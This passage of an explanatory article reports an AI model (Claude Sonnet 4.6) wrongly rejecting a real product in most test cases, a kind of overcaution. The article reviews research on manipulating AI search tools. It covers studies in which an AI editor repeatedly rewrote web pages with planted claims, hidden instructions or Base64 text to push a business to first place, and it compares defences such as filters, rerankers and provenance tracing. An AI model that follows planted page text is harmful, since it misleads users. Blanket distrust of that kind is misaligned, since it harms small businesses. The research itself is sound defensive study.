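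Sonnet 5 then edited one saved page to promote that business, even in trials where Sonnet 5 was also the target model. The target model answered again from the same set of pages, and a judge reported the new ranking. If the business was not first, Sonnet 5 used this feedback to try again, up to 20 times. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, such as adding a ranking to the visible text or an instruction to an image description.

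The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of the 160 runs without edits. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 94% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 58% on Sonnet 5.

The 50% success rate is slightly inflated because 32 of the trials used only eight techniques that had already done well. The rate was 43.5% in the 92 trials that covered all 23 techniques.

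Claims generally work better than instructions here as well. Caville and colleagues measured how far the business rose in the list, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a rise of at least the full length of the list, such as from fifth place to first in a list of five.

| Where the text was added | Average rise with claims | Average rise with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.96 | 0.21 |
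| Link and image descriptions | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Link and image descriptions, encoded | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The encoded text was in Base64, which turns words into a string of letters and digits. It helped only on Haiku 4.5. On Sonnet 5, neither encoded claims nor encoded instructions moved the business.

The editor needed nine attempts to get one wildlife tour operator to first place on Sonnet 5. Vague praise earned the company an honourable mention. Invented review figures moved it to second place, though the model wrote that the company was "claiming to be" top-ranked. When the editor repeated the claim throughout the page, the company dropped off the list. It came first after the editor returned to fewer, more specific claims, and the model then stated the invented figures as fact.

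### Why Claude resisted one test and not the other

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in SearchGEO, but Caville and colleagues succeeded half the time against Claude models. They tested different models, so their Sonnet 5 results cannot show how Sonnet 4.6 would have done. They also promoted real businesses that the saved pages already mentioned, while SearchGEO used invented brands, which a model has good reason to distrust because it finds them nowhere else.

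The number of attempts probably matters most. SearchGEO used fixed text, while Caville and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts with feedback. Only 12 of their 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. Of the 46 trials that ran all 23 techniques on Sonnet 5, none succeeded on the first attempt, but 12 had succeeded by the twentieth.

Haiku 4.5 is the only model both groups tested, so it allows a rough comparison. It recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of the SearchGEO trials. When Caville and colleagues ran all 23 techniques on it, 13% of trials succeeded on the first attempt and 61% within 20 attempts. The similarity between the 12.5% and 13% rates is partly luck, since the questions and attacks differed, but it suggests that repeated attempts explain much of the gap between the two groups' results.

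Persistence has limits. If every attempt in every trial had the same 9.7% chance of success, the share of trials succeeding within 20 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.097)²⁰ ≈ 0.87

The actual share was 50%, so some combinations of question and technique must have worked easily while others almost never did. Edits that had worked on Haiku 4.5 also transferred poorly to the stronger Sonnet 5, where they put the business first only about a fifth of the time.

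An attacker on the open web could also edit a page, ask the tool again and see what changed. This would be slower because the search system has to fetch the new version first, and the other pages in the results may change in the meantime.

### What the tests leave out

Both studies measure what happens after the search has returned the manipulated page, so their rates are much higher than an attacker could expect for a common question on the open web. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also since released newer models that neither study covers. Rates ranged from 0.0% to 31.4% among models of the same period, so there's little basis for guessing how the newer ones would score.

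Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, did test retrieval, with an even milder manipulation. They changed one sentence in each article to mention an invented brand, without praise or instructions. For questions closely related to the article, the search returned the passage with the brand among its top ten results up to 82.2% of the time, and the model named the brand in up to 62.7% of answers. These are the highest rates across several set-ups, most of which used small open models. The search covered only 1,000 articles, and the questions were written from those articles, so the altered passages had far less competition than they would on the web.

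## What defends against it, and what does each defence miss?

Defences can act on a manipulated page at four points: in the search index, during page extraction, inside the model, and when the tool weighs its sources against each other. Defences at any of these points can stop hidden instructions. Extraction filters and training against injected commands do almost nothing to stop a claim planted in visible text, so stopping such claims depends mostly on the search index and on how the tool weighs evidence.

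### Spam rules at the index

On 15 May 2026 Google added AI answers to the wording of its spam policies, which now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists the change as a clarification, so the company presumably thought its rules already covered AI answers. A site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and since April it may also penalise sites based on spam reports from the public.

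Google's older rules cover many of the same tactics. They ban hidden text, cloaking and scaled content abuse (producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings). The ban on scaled content abuse includes spreading the pages over several sites to hide how many there are, as someone building a large synthetic consensus might do. Google also applies it to writing a separate page for every likely fan-out query to manipulate AI answers.

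Google's cloaking rule forbids sites from showing search engines different content from what users see. Tenable's test site showed the same harmless page to users and search engines and a manipulated version only to ChatGPT, so Google's crawler would have found nothing wrong. Google's penalties also apply only to its own results, so a page that Google removes can still reach a tool that uses another index.

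Google's site reputation policy covers outside material that a well-ranked site hosts mainly so that the material can benefit from the site's ranking. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties for this stopped affecting results in the European Economic Area on 30 August. Google may instead rank that part of the site separately there.

### Is Google enforcing them?

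The most detailed evidence comes from Lily Ray, the search consultant who tipped off Germain. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined "best software" lists in which a company ranks its own product, usually first. She collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best software" queries on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited 323 of these lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that published the list. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that by October that share had risen to 83% and citations of such lists had fallen by 38%.

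Ray believes Google changed how it treats these lists. The 69% figure can't show that, because she has no earlier figure to compare it with, and little-known companies may never have had much chance of a recommendation. The rise to 83% is better evidence. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites Google has penalised.

The evidence on ordinary search results also conflicts. Ray found that more than 40 sites with many self-promoting lists began losing traffic around 20 January 2026. PPC Land reports on a larger dataset in which software vendors' lists had a median traffic gain after that date. Both findings could be true, because many of the sites Ray studied had also mass-produced AI-written pages, and Google may have demoted them for that. The sites in GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update*, a consultant's collection of case studies,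 had similar problems with bulk content.

Enforcement against bulk content would miss a single false article like Germain's. Discounting self-praise would miss cases where a company pays someone else to publish the list, as clients of the Chinese network did.

Google's John Mueller said in October that the company's systems would eventually catch up with such lists (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Germain's article changed answers within 24 hours, so an attacker who needs only a few days of false answers may be finished before Google's systems catch up.

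### Dropping text that nobody can see

Rendering each page in a browser and keeping only the visible text takes more time and computing power than stripping out the markup.

Filtering out hidden text can remove legitimate content. Google's hidden-text policy permits closed accordions and tabs, tooltips, and descriptions for screen readers. A filter that keeps only what is on the screen when the page loads would lose a shop's opening hours if they were in a closed tab. Opening every tab would preserve the hours, but it would also preserve any instruction an attacker had hidden in a rarely opened tab.

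Even a perfect hidden-text filter would remove only the weaker manipulations. In SearchGEO, hidden text rarely worked, and visible pages that looked like good evidence did far better. The filter would also miss manipulated text on a cloaked page, because that text is fully visible in the version the server sends to the tool. The tool could request the page again, posing as an ordinary browser, and compare the two versions, but legitimate pages also change between visits.

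Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, tested a blunter filter on llms.txt, a file in which a site owner can give AI tools a summary of the site and a list of links. The filter removes the prose and keeps only the links. They gave a model the same ordinary evidence each time and changed only the file. With a manipulated file, 21 of 24 answers adopted the attacker's target. With the filter applied, they found no such answers, though they could not classify one of the 24.

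That filter also discards any useful summary, but the loss matters little for now. Google ignores llms.txt in search, and Qian and colleagues cite a separate test in which none of 15 AI tools requested the file.

### Teaching the model to ignore commands

Developers train models to treat retrieved text as information rather than instructions, and the newest results are strong. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's safety report, or system card, for Claude Opus 5 lists a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

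Developers also add defences around the model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for attacks. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension, including both the model and its added safeguards, against an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. PYMNTS reports that the attacks had a 1% success rate and calls this a meaningful risk.

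Ye and colleagues showed that marking text can fail because a passage's style can outweigh the tag around it. Classifiers can raise false alarms. Many of the pages that matched Khodayari and colleagues' search were tutorials and news about prompt injection, and blocking them would make a tool less useful to anyone researching the subject.

None of these defences addresses planted claims, so a model could have a 0% attack success rate on every injection test and still recommend a product because of a false page.

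### Warning the model about bad sources

A developer can also tell the model to be sceptical. Chen and colleagues warned three of the models in SearchGEO to examine their sources, check claims against other pages and watch for signs of injection. They based the warning on guidance from the security organisation OWASP.

| Model | Attack success without warning | With warning | Relative reduction |
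|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 36% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 65% |

The warning helped least with Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, which still recommended the attacker's product in about a quarter of the trials. A warning adds an instruction to check sources but no new way to check them, and three planted pages that make the same claim will pass a simple comparison.

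Chen and colleagues also ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with its default settings. Attacks succeeded less often on two of them, but the success rate of forged authority pages rose by 31.8 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash. Developers therefore can't assume a set-up that protects one model will protect another.

### Why controlling actions leaves the answer exposed

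Some designs limit what untrusted text can do even if it fools a model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted pages. The software running the program tracks where each value came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as emailing a private file to an address found on a web page.

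CaMeL does not stop a page from supplying false information, as Saxton's fake council page shows. If a user asks what the bin subscription costs, the program fetches the page, has the second model extract the price and reports it, even if the page falsely lists the service as free. The user asked for every step, and the page's text has not changed which actions the program takes. Debenedetti and colleagues put attacks that change only the content of a summary outside CaMeL's scope.

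Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent, has the same limit. Such designs matter a great deal for an agent that can send email or spend money, but an attacker targeting an AI search tool wants to change the answer itself.

### Finding where a claim began

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose three pages make the same claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their authors worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one person wrote all three, the chance is still one in ten.

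A tool could trace each page's citations back to the first source. In SearchGEO's most successful attack, this would have shown that all three planted pages relied on one forged authority. Tracing citations would not expose a synthetic consensus whose pages never cite each other.

To expose that, the tool would need to know who made the pages. Tang and colleagues could connect the accounts in the Chinese network only by comparing many articles. A model that receives ten pages for one question can't make that comparison, but a company that runs a search index could make it in advance.

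Counting how often other sites recommend a company is easier but much less safe. Ray found that the companies named in AI Overviews tended to have more links and mentions elsewhere on the web. Counting those mentions protects well-known brands against a newcomer with one self-promotional page, but a network that publishes hundreds of thousands of articles can create fake mentions.

Qian and colleagues propose requiring independent support for high-stakes claims. Requiring it for every claim would also suppress true information, since a new café may be the only source for its own opening hours.

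### Demoting pages written to be cited

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) developed GEO Defender, a defence against attackers who rewrite existing pages to suit the preferences of AI search tools, for example with more statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing. The rewritten pages keep the facts of the originals and contain no hidden text.

In the tests, each query came with ten pages, one of which had been rewritten. A small model called a reranker, which reorders search results by relevance, chose five of the pages, and a larger model wrote the answer from those.

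The first part of GEO Defender retrains the reranker. Li and colleagues showed it rewritten pages alongside their originals and other relevant pages, and trained it to prefer the ordinary pages. They converted the reranker's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the candidates, then measured how training changed each page's share:

r = ln(share after training ÷ share before training)

Training minimises this loss, where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β sets the strength of the preference:

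loss = −ln σ(β × [r(ordinary page) − r(rewritten page)])

In an invented example with β = 1, training lowers the rewritten page's share from 40% to 10%, so its r is ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. An ordinary page rises from 20% to 30%, so its r is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The difference is about 1.79, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. A further term penalises the reranker for treating the two ordinary pages differently, which keeps it from promoting just one of them.

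The second part gives the larger model written guidance. The larger model answers practice questions, and another model compares the good answers with the bad ones to write and revise notes on signs of manipulation, honest pages that look suspicious, and borderline cases. An answer is bad if it relies on the rewritten page or ignores too much of the ordinary evidence. The finished notes go into the prompt for every later question.

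Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples of three rewriting methods, then tested it on 616 examples of seven methods. Across five models, it cut average attack success from 50.32% to 6.20%. The models used ordinary pages 94.12% as much as they did when no page had been rewritten. The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributed:

| Defence | Attack success | Use of ordinary pages |
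|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written guidance only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Reranker and guidance | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker provided most of the protection, with almost no loss of ordinary evidence. The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 use less of all evidence, both poisoned and ordinary. A filter for text that a language model finds statistically unusual barely helped any of the five models, because the rewritten pages read like normal prose.

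An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, even though the page's facts matched the original's. The reranker chose five pages out of ten, so an average unrewritten page would reach the model half the time, and part of the 50.32% was probably ordinary citation. With the defence, the rate was 6.20%, which seems to mean that the defence nearly excluded the rewritten page instead of only cancelling its advantage. The defence might also exclude a page that an honest author had improved in the same way, and the measure of ordinary evidence would not show this.

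Li and colleagues did not test planted claims. A plainly written false page might pass the reranker easily, because the reranker learned to recognise a style of writing.

### When a tool trusts too little

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in SearchGEO's main test. But in the smaller test on add-ons for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, which is real, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages.

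Ten cases about one product can't show how often Claude wrongly rejects things in general, but they illustrate why attack success is a poor measure on its own. A model that rejected every unfamiliar product would have a 0% attack success rate, but it would harm small and new businesses. Chen and colleagues add that false rejections can help an attacker when fabricated brands fill a category, because real brands lose credibility too.

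### Where does honest optimisation end?

Nestaas and colleagues argue that persuasive text on a web page may not break any rules. Shops have always praised their own goods, and a seller can do so without hiding anything or making a false factual claim.

Google treats pages written mainly to manipulate AI answers as spam, but accepts the same pages if they were written because readers need them. Li and colleagues likewise hold that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than in method. But neither a reranker nor a human reviewer can read intent from a page, so they have to judge by signs such as style and volume, which honest pages can also have.

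Google's guide for site owners also discourages paid or arranged praise without banning it. It lists "inauthentic mentions" among the tactics they can ignore and says these are less helpful than they seem. In July 2026, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and reviews written for an undisclosed incentive. This guideline is easier to apply fairly because whether a reviewer was paid and disclosed it is a matter of fact.

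Truth and disclosure would make a better general test than purpose. That test would rule out Germain's contest and the forged authorities but still let an honest page add accurate statistics. It would not settle the case of a company that openly ranks itself first on its own site. A person reading that page can see who wrote it and discount the ranking, but someone reading an AI answer can't do so if the answer repeats the ranking without naming its author. The tool's developer is better placed than the company to add the author's name.

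### What a user can check

The most useful check is to open the cited pages and see who published them, but few people do. A 2025 Pew Research study that Ray cites found that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. When Ray looked up the best system for selling online courses, the summary cited a ranking by Oasis LMS, which sells such a system and had ranked itself first.

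If several pages agree, the next check is whether they share an origin. Warning signs include the same unusual phrase or figure on every page, publication dates within a few days of each other, and links that all lead back to one article. Searching for the phrase in quotation marks often finds the other copies. Comparing publication times would have exposed the posts that Liu and colleagues bought from a GEO company.

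These checks can't reveal hidden text or pages that influenced the answer but aren't among its links. For a decision about health or money, it is safer to confirm the claim with a source the seller doesn't control, such as a regulator's register. A claim supported only by the party that benefits from it is best treated as an advertisement.
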